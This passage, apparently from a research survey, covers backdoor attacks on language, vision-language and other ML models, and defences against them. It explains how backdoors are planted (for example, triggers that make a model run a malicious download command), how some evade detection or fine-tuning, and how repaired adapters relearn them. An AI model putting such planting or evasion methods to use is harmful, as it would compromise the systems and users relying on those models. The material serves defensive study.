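Simply deleting b from the weights stops most attacks but makes the model less safe, because b overlaps with the directions the model uses when it refuses harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, the share of harmful answers rose by 14.0 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions, collects them as the columns of a matrix R, and keeps only the part of b that lies outside them:

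u = b − RRᵀb

It then replaces each weight matrix W that produces a layer's output with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

Because bᵀu = ‖u‖², this makes bᵀW′ zero, so these matrices no longer contribute in the backdoor direction. It leaves RᵀW unchanged, because u is orthogonal to every refusal direction. A further correction handles small errors that build up from layer to layer. In the same test, the full method limited the rise in harmful answers to 5.8 points.

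Across six attacks, NEEDLE reduced average attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen, with less than 1% loss of capability. It removed the code backdoor completely. The highest remaining attack success rate was 15.5%, for a backdoor that made Qwen refuse harmless requests. Because this backdoor's target behavior is itself refusal, which NEEDLE is designed to preserve, the method also preserves part of the backdoor. If b lay entirely within the refusal directions, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible. An attacker who expects NEEDLE might therefore choose a target that overlaps with refusal as much as possible.

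### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a dummy backdoor with a trigger of their own and then remove it, as Iwahana and colleagues propose. If the two triggers shift the model's activations in nearly the same direction, training the model to ignore the dummy trigger should also weaken the attacker's. BackFlush similarly removes the attacker's backdoor by making the model unlearn harmless extra data.

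The defender first fine-tunes a downloaded model on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger and are paired with harmful answers, and on 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. The defender then fine-tunes it on 200 requests with the dummy trigger, now paired with refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell to 1.0% for the random string, 7.1% for the Shakespearean style and 2.0% for the sentence structure. On Qwen and Mistral models of similar size, it was at most 3.0%. The process took less than nine minutes on one GPU. Helpfulness rose slightly on Llama but fell by about half a point on Mistral.

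The test counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase. The last stage of training consists entirely of refusals, so the model may score well only because it has become quicker to refuse anything harmful. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since fine-tuning on refusals alone left attack success between 24% and 88%.

The defender needs to know the attacker's aim, though not the trigger. When the dummy backdoor produced an insult and the unknown one produced harmful answers, removing the dummy reduced attack success only from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama. On Mistral, attack success rose from 82.8% to 83.8%. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different aims, but nobody can list every aim an attacker might have. They also haven't tested the defense against an attacker who designs a backdoor to shift the activations in an unusual direction.

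Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that unlearning can transfer between backdoors with quite different effects. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then unlearned one backdoor at a time by adding its trigger to ordinary text and training the model to continue as if the trigger weren't there. This took 20 training steps, with the trigger in about 10 of the 1,024 texts at each step. The defender must know the trigger being unlearned, but not the others.

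In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the two backdoors that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not suppress it. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor also weakened the French and German backdoors in a model that had acquired those two during its original pretraining and the others later.

To explain which backdoors are removed together, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each part of the model changed during unlearning. They compared the changes from unlearning one backdoor with those needed to remove another. The closer the two sets of changes were, the lower the other backdoor's success rate, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success stayed high until the changes were similar enough, then dropped sharply.

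Llama-3.1-8B still produced the two fixed sentences almost every time after the researchers had unlearned any of the other kinds of backdoor. This is a serious gap, because a real attacker may well want one exact output, such as a particular command.

All eight triggers in the main experiments were also sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd words in groups of three. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The shared format might also explain why they saw transfer between backdoors with different aims while Iwahana and colleagues saw little. A defender using this method would be safer planting many different kinds of triggers.

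### How quickly a repaired adapter relearns its backdoor

Many people customise language models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights W alone and trains a small addition to them:

W + 2BA

The addition is called an adapter. In the experiments below, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so the adapter has less than 1% as many parameters as the model. People share adapters on public hubs, where an attacker can publish one with a backdoor.

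Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, trained such adapters on 1,000 clean instructions and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was a short code comment, and the target was a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. Their basic repair adds a phrase to some prompts, measures how the adapter's output changes, and removes the main direction of change, u, from B:

B′ = B − uuᵀB

The defender doesn't need the trigger to find the direction. Polite endings such as "thank you" gave nearly the same one, because the output of such a small adapter can change in only a few directions. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the repair reduced attack success from 60.4% to 0% on prompts with 20 different endings.

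Fu and Gao then tested for reactivation, as Min and colleagues had done with image classifiers. They merged the repaired adapter into the model, attached a new one and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table shows attack success after each epoch.

| Starting point | Before (%) | One epoch (%) | Two epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired adapter, one direction removed | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Clean base model | 0 | 0 | 100 |
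| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0 | 0 | 41.7 |
| Repaired adapter, six directions removed from both A and B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The same, with directions from a clean adapter added | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |

The repaired adapter clearly kept part of the backdoor. Its average error on the poisoned examples during the first epoch was 0.40, compared with 2.27 for the clean base model. But the clean model also reached 100% after the second epoch, so the remaining backdoor saved an attacker only one pass through five examples, and an attacker who could make one pass could presumably make another. The result is good evidence that the repair hid the backdoor without erasing it, but weaker evidence that this puts users in much more danger.

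Removing more directions gave the adapter the same protection as the clean base model, but it also removed about two thirds of B, measured by its norm. Deleting the adapter altogether gives the same protection. The version in the last row adds directions from an adapter trained on clean data. By the same kind of measure, the result is almost as large as that clean adapter (9.9 against 10.1), while what is left of the original is only 1.3. A defender with a good clean adapter might simply use it instead. The 25% is also based on only three of 12 test prompts, and a larger test gave 43%.

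Fu and Gao report that other repairs also failed. Attack success returned to between 91.7% and 100% after one epoch with fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning, an earlier projection method and NEEDLE. Even before that epoch, NEEDLE had left attack success at 27.5% on the prompts with 20 endings. Fu and Gao's version of NEEDLE removes only the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside a direction used for clean behaviour, whereas Kim and colleagues' original formula removes the whole backdoor component. This difference could explain the 27.5%, but it does little to explain the reactivation, since attack success also returned to 100% with another method that removed the full direction.

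The basic repair has limits even without retraining. It barely affected one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, whose backdoor was spread over all eight directions. When the trigger was a sentence with a double negative, 54.2% of attacks still succeeded. The repair also more than doubled the average answer length of a clean adapter trained to give short answers, so a defender needs some reason to suspect an adapter before repairing it.

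### Repairing vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images. A connecting layer, or adapter, translates the output of an image network into a form the language model can use, and developers often fine-tune only this layer. In a backdoor attack on these models, the trigger is usually in the image and the attacker's target output is text. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* defends against these attacks at each query. A defender who has the weights can also repair the connecting layer. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses perturbations to decide which of the layer's channels to repair, and reports attack success near zero.

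Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, developed a repair called OrthoPurify. The defender needs the original weights from before fine-tuning and a few clean images with text, but not the trigger. The method has three steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect ones and find the ten main directions of the change.
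2. Fine-tune the original weights on 64 clean examples for eight steps, and find the ten main directions of that change.
3. Remove from the suspect weights any direction that differs from the clean ones by more than 50 degrees.

This works because fine-tuning on clean and on poisoned data changes the weights in mostly the same directions. In six attacks on the model LLaVA-1.5, most of the leading directions were within 30 degrees of a clean one, while one was more than 70 degrees away. If D contains the directions to remove and ΔW is the change in the weights, the repaired weights are

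W′ = W − ΔW DDᵀ

Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify on two models, two tasks and six attacks, and attack success was 0% in all 24 combinations. Fine-tuning LLaVA on 1,000 clean examples left a patch trigger working 98.4% of the time on image captions. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left average attack success between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack, so the choice of direction matters. They also tested an attack that trains the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions. OrthoPurify still removed the backdoor after they lowered the threshold to 20 degrees, and any stronger constraint on the attack made the backdoor stop working.

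In the reactivation test, the researchers retrained repaired LLaVA models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. As few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate in models repaired by fine-pruning or CLP, another pruning method. The rate rose much more slowly in models repaired by OrthoPurify.

This result is better than that of Fu and Gao's basic repair, possibly because OrthoPurify removed more of the backdoor. It removed three to seven directions in the LLaVA captioning tests, and Fu and Gao found that the backdoor returned more slowly as they removed more directions. But the two tests used different models and amounts of poison. Yang and colleagues also did not retrain a model that had never had a backdoor, so their result shows that OrthoPurify left less of the backdoor than the pruning methods did, but not whether it left any.

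## Undetectable backdoors and proofs about removal

Experiments on removal cover only the attacks researchers think to try, so a repaired model that passes every test may still respond to an untested trigger. Proofs can cover every attack of a given kind. One of the best-known proofs, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), shows that under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

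Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on applications it held back. But the company has planted a backdoor and kept a secret key. With the key, it can change a few details in any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this as a service.

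Suppose a coin flip decides whether the bank receives an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can correctly guess which one it is noticeably more than half the time. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper gives one construction for algorithms that can only query the model and another for algorithms that can also read its weights.

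### A backdoor that checks a signature

In a digital signature scheme, the owner signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check a signature with the public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The attacker treats most of each input as a message m and the rest, such as the low-order digits, as a possible signature z. Next to the original classifier h, the attacker adds a signature checker:

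output = the opposite of h(m, z) if z is a valid signature of m, and h(m, z) otherwise

An ordinary application almost certainly does not contain a valid signature, so accuracy stays the same. To use the backdoor, the attacker replaces z with a signature of m.

Someone who can only query the two models would have to forge a signature to find an input on which they differ. Someone who can read the weights might notice the checker, because this construction does not hide it, but still could not find an input that activates it, so trigger reconstruction would fail. Even after seeing many triggered inputs, outsiders could not make substitute triggers of the kind Sun and colleagues made.

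Fine-tuning may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a few times its size, so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and returns their majority answer. A small change to one weight can affect at most one copy, so the majority answer stays the same and every gradient is zero. A defender would notice that training had no effect, but the backdoor would remain. Copying the model through ordinary queries, as Shafieinejad and colleagues did to remove watermarks, would avoid the problem, but it takes far more work than a repair.

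### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The second construction withstands inspection of the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that leaves a network's first layer random and trains only the last. The classifier is

h(x) = the sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution, draws the offsets bᵢ at random, and then learns the weights wᵢ. The attacker instead picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ · k is 3.5, adding k raises the sum to 3.6 and changes the cosine to −0.81. Because every term changes sign, the total does too, and the classifier gives the opposite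 answer.

Telling these vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who demands proof of correct training would also have to supply or certify the randomness. One weakness of the backdoor is that its trigger, k, is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find k by subtracting one from the other.

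The result also limits robustness testing. If such a backdoor exists for a training method that normally produces perfectly robust classifiers, no efficient test can distinguish a robust classifier from one in which a small change to any input can flip the output. This does not contradict the certified radius, which covers only small changes to a smoothed classifier's input.

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). Their main test used inputs with 64 coordinates and a key that changed ten of them. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. In their first version, the key flipped 83% to 87% of predictions, depending on the run. Forcing gᵢ · k closer to a half raised this to at least 99.8%. None of their six statistical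 checks on the weights and predictions revealed the backdoor.

Replacing the key with a random vector flipped 49% of predictions, so even a random change of this size makes the classifier's output unreliable. The key's L2 size is about 6.3 in this test, which is a large change. In theory, the trigger is small relative to the number of coordinates, but this test has only 64 coordinates, too few to show that.

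The statistical checks are also weak evidence of undetectability, because they test for general departures from a Gaussian rather than for a hidden direction. Collins and colleagues did not test whether the underlying problem is hard at these sizes, and they warn against assuming that it is. They also left out further training, smoothing, and detectors that choose each query based on earlier answers. A company that keeps logs might notice the same offset recurring in otherwise unrelated inputs, and a proof about the model alone does not rule this out.

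### Averaging over nearby inputs

Since detection can fail, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose to neutralise a possible backdoor without looking for it. Their method, which they call immunisation, is a form of randomised smoothing that averages the model's outputs instead of taking a vote. The outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the guarantee needs no assumptions about the model. For any two inputs x and y and noise of strength σ, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

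|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (3.84/σ) ‖x − y‖

A trigger therefore has little effect when the noise is much larger than the trigger. To keep the output from moving by more than 0.5, the noise level σ must be 7.7 times the trigger's L2 size. About 1,500 queries are enough to estimate the average output to within 0.1 with 99.9% confidence, regardless of the size of the input.

Averaging also blurs the model's correct answers. The proof assumes that the inputs are spread uniformly over some region and that the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance. With d input values, the average error then grows by at most

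2Lσ√d

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. Even a trigger of size 0.1, as small as those in the RAB experiments, requires σ = 0.77, which makes the bound about 85L. Keeping the bound below 0.1 would require an L so small that the true answer could change by only 0.07 between an all-black and an all-white image. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for images, though the actual loss may be much smaller. A defender can instead measure that loss on clean data, because the limit on the trigger's effect doesn't depend on any assumption about the true answers.

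An attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. Noise would normally break the signature backdoor, since one wrong digit invalidates a signature. The attacker can prevent this with an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it after damage, as long as the trigger is much larger than the noise. Neutralising such a trigger may take so much noise that the model is no longer useful. The implementation by Collins and colleagues would be an extreme case. Noise with σ = 0.1 would typically shift each cosine by 0.8 of a full turn, making the classifier's answers close to random, but the trigger is 63 times larger than this noise.

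### When the whole neighbourhood is wrong

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that smoothing is not an effective defence against a malicious backdoor, even if it is useful against adversarial examples. Smoothing works only if the model is right on most inputs near the given one, and an attacker can make the model wrong on all of them. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

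The two papers are compatible because the 2022 guarantee limits how much a small change to the input can move the answer, but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. The later paper describes a tax authority that buys a model to detect fraud. The seller might offer tax evaders a small change that gets any filing approved, which is the threat that immunisation addresses. Or the seller might keep a secret list of people whose filings the model always flags. The model can then flag every similar filing too, so averaging over those filings still gives the wrong answer.

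An attacker can corrupt a whole neighbourhood of inputs without reducing measured accuracy. Suppose inputs have 100 coordinates and are spread evenly over a ball. The inner ball with half the radius holds only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about one part in 10³⁰. An attacker who targets the centre can corrupt the whole inner ball, and a test on random inputs will almost certainly not include any point from it.

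### Reconstructing the answer from distant points

The alternative is to query the model far from the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues borrow this idea from methods for correcting unreliable programs. If a program adds numbers correctly most of the time, a user who distrusts its answer for x + y can pick a random number u, have the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer removes most errors, without the user having to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

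Their simplest method applies when the right answer is a linear function of the inputs, or very nearly so. Let x* be the input in question. The defender then follows five steps:

1. Pick a random point x from the whole range of inputs.
2. Draw a line from x* through x to the edge of the range, and pick a second point x′ on it.
3. Ask the model for its answers at x and x′.
4. Extend the straight line through those two answers back to x*.
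5. Repeat with new points, discard pairs whose distances from x* are too similar, and return the median.

If x and x′ lie at distances r and r′ from x*, the estimate in step 4 is

(r′f(x) − r f(x′)) / (r′ − r)

For example, suppose the right answer is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 1, which equals 1 at x* = (0, 0). The attacker has made the model answer −5 there and at all nearby points. The defender picks (0.3, 0.4), at distance 0.5 from x*, and (0.48, 0.64), at distance 0.8, where the model correctly answers 2.7 and 3.72. The estimate at x* is (0.8 × 2.7 − 0.5 × 3.72)/0.3 = 1, which is correct and doesn't use the model's answer of −5.

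The rule for picking x′ must make it as random as x. Each point, taken individually, is then equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so a model that is right on 99% of inputs is right at each point with 99% probability, whichever x* the attacker chose. Choosing x′ evenly along the line would place it near x* too often, because in many dimensions nearly all the volume lies far from x*. With n input values and a line of length t, the correct density for the distance r from x* is nrⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ. An occasional pair will still include a corrupted point, but the median stays accurate because at most 32% of the remaining pairs can contain a large error.

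Because of the same geometry, extending the line back to x* magnifies any error in the model's answers. With 100 input values, half of all points fall between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way to the edge, so the two points are usually close together compared with their distance from x*.

The guarantee assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region (one without dents or holes) inside a ball of radius 1. On at least 99% of these inputs, the true labels must lie within δ/(20n) of some linear function, where n is the number of input values, and the model's answers must lie within δ/(20n) of the labels. Then, for every input x*, the method's answer is within δ of that linear function, except with negligible probability. With 100 input values and δ = 0.1, the model's answers must be within 0.00005 of the labels on those inputs. The attacker can still control where the method's answer falls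 within δ of the linear function.

The method needs only query access and no labelled data. However, it uses at least 320 pairs of queries as published, while about 100 accurate labelled examples are enough to learn a linear function of 100 inputs from scratch. A refined version removes systematic bias and reduces the growth in error from roughly n to n⁰·⁹, or from 100 to 63 in this example, ignoring constants, but it requires some labelled data whose noise is not malicious. Another version handles polynomials by querying more points on the line, but small errors then grow much faster.

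For some yes-or-no questions, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can clean the whole model at once. They write the true function as a weighted sum of simple patterns and assume that every pattern has a substantial weight. The defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from clean data. The attacker has almost no influence on the result, because any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of patterns. For example, the method works for decision trees that check up to six of 64 yes-or-no variables per input, but only if the suspect model errs on fewer than about seven inputs in a million.

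These proofs require the true function to have a known structure. Nobody knows such a structure for deciding whether a photograph shows a truck, so the method does not yet apply to image classifiers. Another proof shows that if the labels follow no pattern, cleaning a model through queries is no more efficient than learning from new data.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask a different question: when a suspicious input arrives, can a defender who has the model tell whether it is a trigger? They define a game in four steps:

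1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks one input x* as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer at x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker has chosen f. Otherwise the attacker could put an anomaly into f and remove it in f*, and the defender would have no way to tell the original from the altered version.

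If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on ε and the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender almost always wins when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To do so, the defender trains many new models on small random samples labelled by the suspect model, and rejects the input if most of them disagree with the suspect model about it.

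Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that it probably includes none of the altered ones. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε of one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs, and the defender fails about 0.15% of the time. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game because the defender can use larger samples. But large neural networks have VC dimensions in the millions or more. With a VC dimension of one million, the same calculation gives a 1% failure rate only if the backdoor affects fewer than one input in a billion.

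Real defenders also have limited time. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, that class has an efficient defence. They also prove that the class of all reasonably small circuits has no efficient defence, assuming that secure program obfuscation is possible. Their attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored program contains a modified key that reveals nothing about the answer at the trigger x*, and it stores the wrong answer for x* separately. Obfuscation hides this structure, so the defender cannot detect the backdoor even when given the trigger.

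Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every network. But the proof uses a function with no regularity, whereas a useful classifier follows patterns that a defender can learn.

Defending a decision tree against backdoors can take much less computation than learning one. When inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, the defender can just count how many questions the tree asks before it answers. In a tree with 1,000 possible end points, a random input needs more than 20 questions less than 0.1% of the time. Suppose the original and backdoored trees both answered x* within 20 questions. Those questions would fix at most 40 bits, and the trees would disagree on every input that shares those bits, which is at least one in 2⁴⁰ of all inputs. If the attacker may only change the tree's answers on a smaller fraction of inputs than that, at least one of the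 trees must ask more than 20 questions at x*. It is almost certainly the backdoored one, because x* was chosen at random after the attacker had fixed the original tree.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* nearly reverses this game's assumptions by having nature choose the true function and the attacker choose the input. That seems closer to the situation of a company that classifies photographs, whose attacker chooses the trigger but not what trucks look like.

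### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

An owner's watermark has to survive the same methods that a defender uses against malicious backdoors. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove a relation between the two. For every classification task that a program of size S can learn to a low error ε, at least one of three things exists:

| What exists | What it does | Computing resources |
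|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The owner releases an accurate model and has secret queries that look like ordinary inputs. Anyone using the model gets more than 2ε of them wrong, while someone who trains independently can do better. | The owner uses S, and removers have less than about √S |
| Adversarial defence | The defender's model gets at most 7ε of an attacker's queries wrong, or the defender notices the attack. It rarely rejects ordinary inputs. | The defender uses about S, and attackers have less than about √S |
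| Transferable attack | The attacker's queries look ordinary, but every defender gets more than 2ε of them wrong, even with a model trained from scratch. | Both sides have about S |

The proof sets up a contest between an owner who plants watermarks and a thief who tries to answer the owner's secret queries correctly or recognise them. If the best thief usually wins, the defender can run the thief's strategy on each batch of queries and reject the batch when the strategy's answers differ too much from the model's. If the best owner usually wins, the secret queries are hard for anyone using the marked model. They form a watermark if someone who trains independently can answer them, and a transferable attack if nobody can.

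Głuch and colleagues construct a task with encrypted inputs to show that transferable attacks can exist. The task is to say which side of a hidden line a point is on, and half of the points arrive encrypted. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks a point close to it and sends that point encrypted. The defender is unusually likely to misclassify the point but cannot tell that it is a difficult case. The answers to encrypted points are also encrypted and can take many valid forms, so this task falls slightly outside the main theorem. Głuch and colleagues also prove that any task with a transferable attack yields a basic cryptographic building block, which suggests that simple tasks do not have such attacks.

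Under the theorem, some tasks can have both a watermark and a defence. For tasks with a limited VC dimension, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power, and some of these tasks also allow a watermark that resists fast removers. The conflict that Szyller and Asokan measured between watermarking and adversarial training is therefore specific to particular methods and does not follow from this proof.

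The definitions also differ from practice. The abstract pictures that Adi and colleagues used would not count as a watermark under these definitions, because a thief can tell they are not ordinary inputs. With ε = 1%, a watermark only has to push the thief's error above 2%, while a defence may let an attacker raise the error to 7%. Both guarantees also assume a much weaker opponent, limited to well under a million operations if the owner or defender performs 10¹².

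The proof does not show how to find the watermark, defence or attack for a given task, because the contest ranges over every program of the allowed size. Its guarantees apply as tasks grow, and even then may not hold at every size. The owner of a CIFAR-10 classifier therefore cannot use the theorem to learn which of the three exists.
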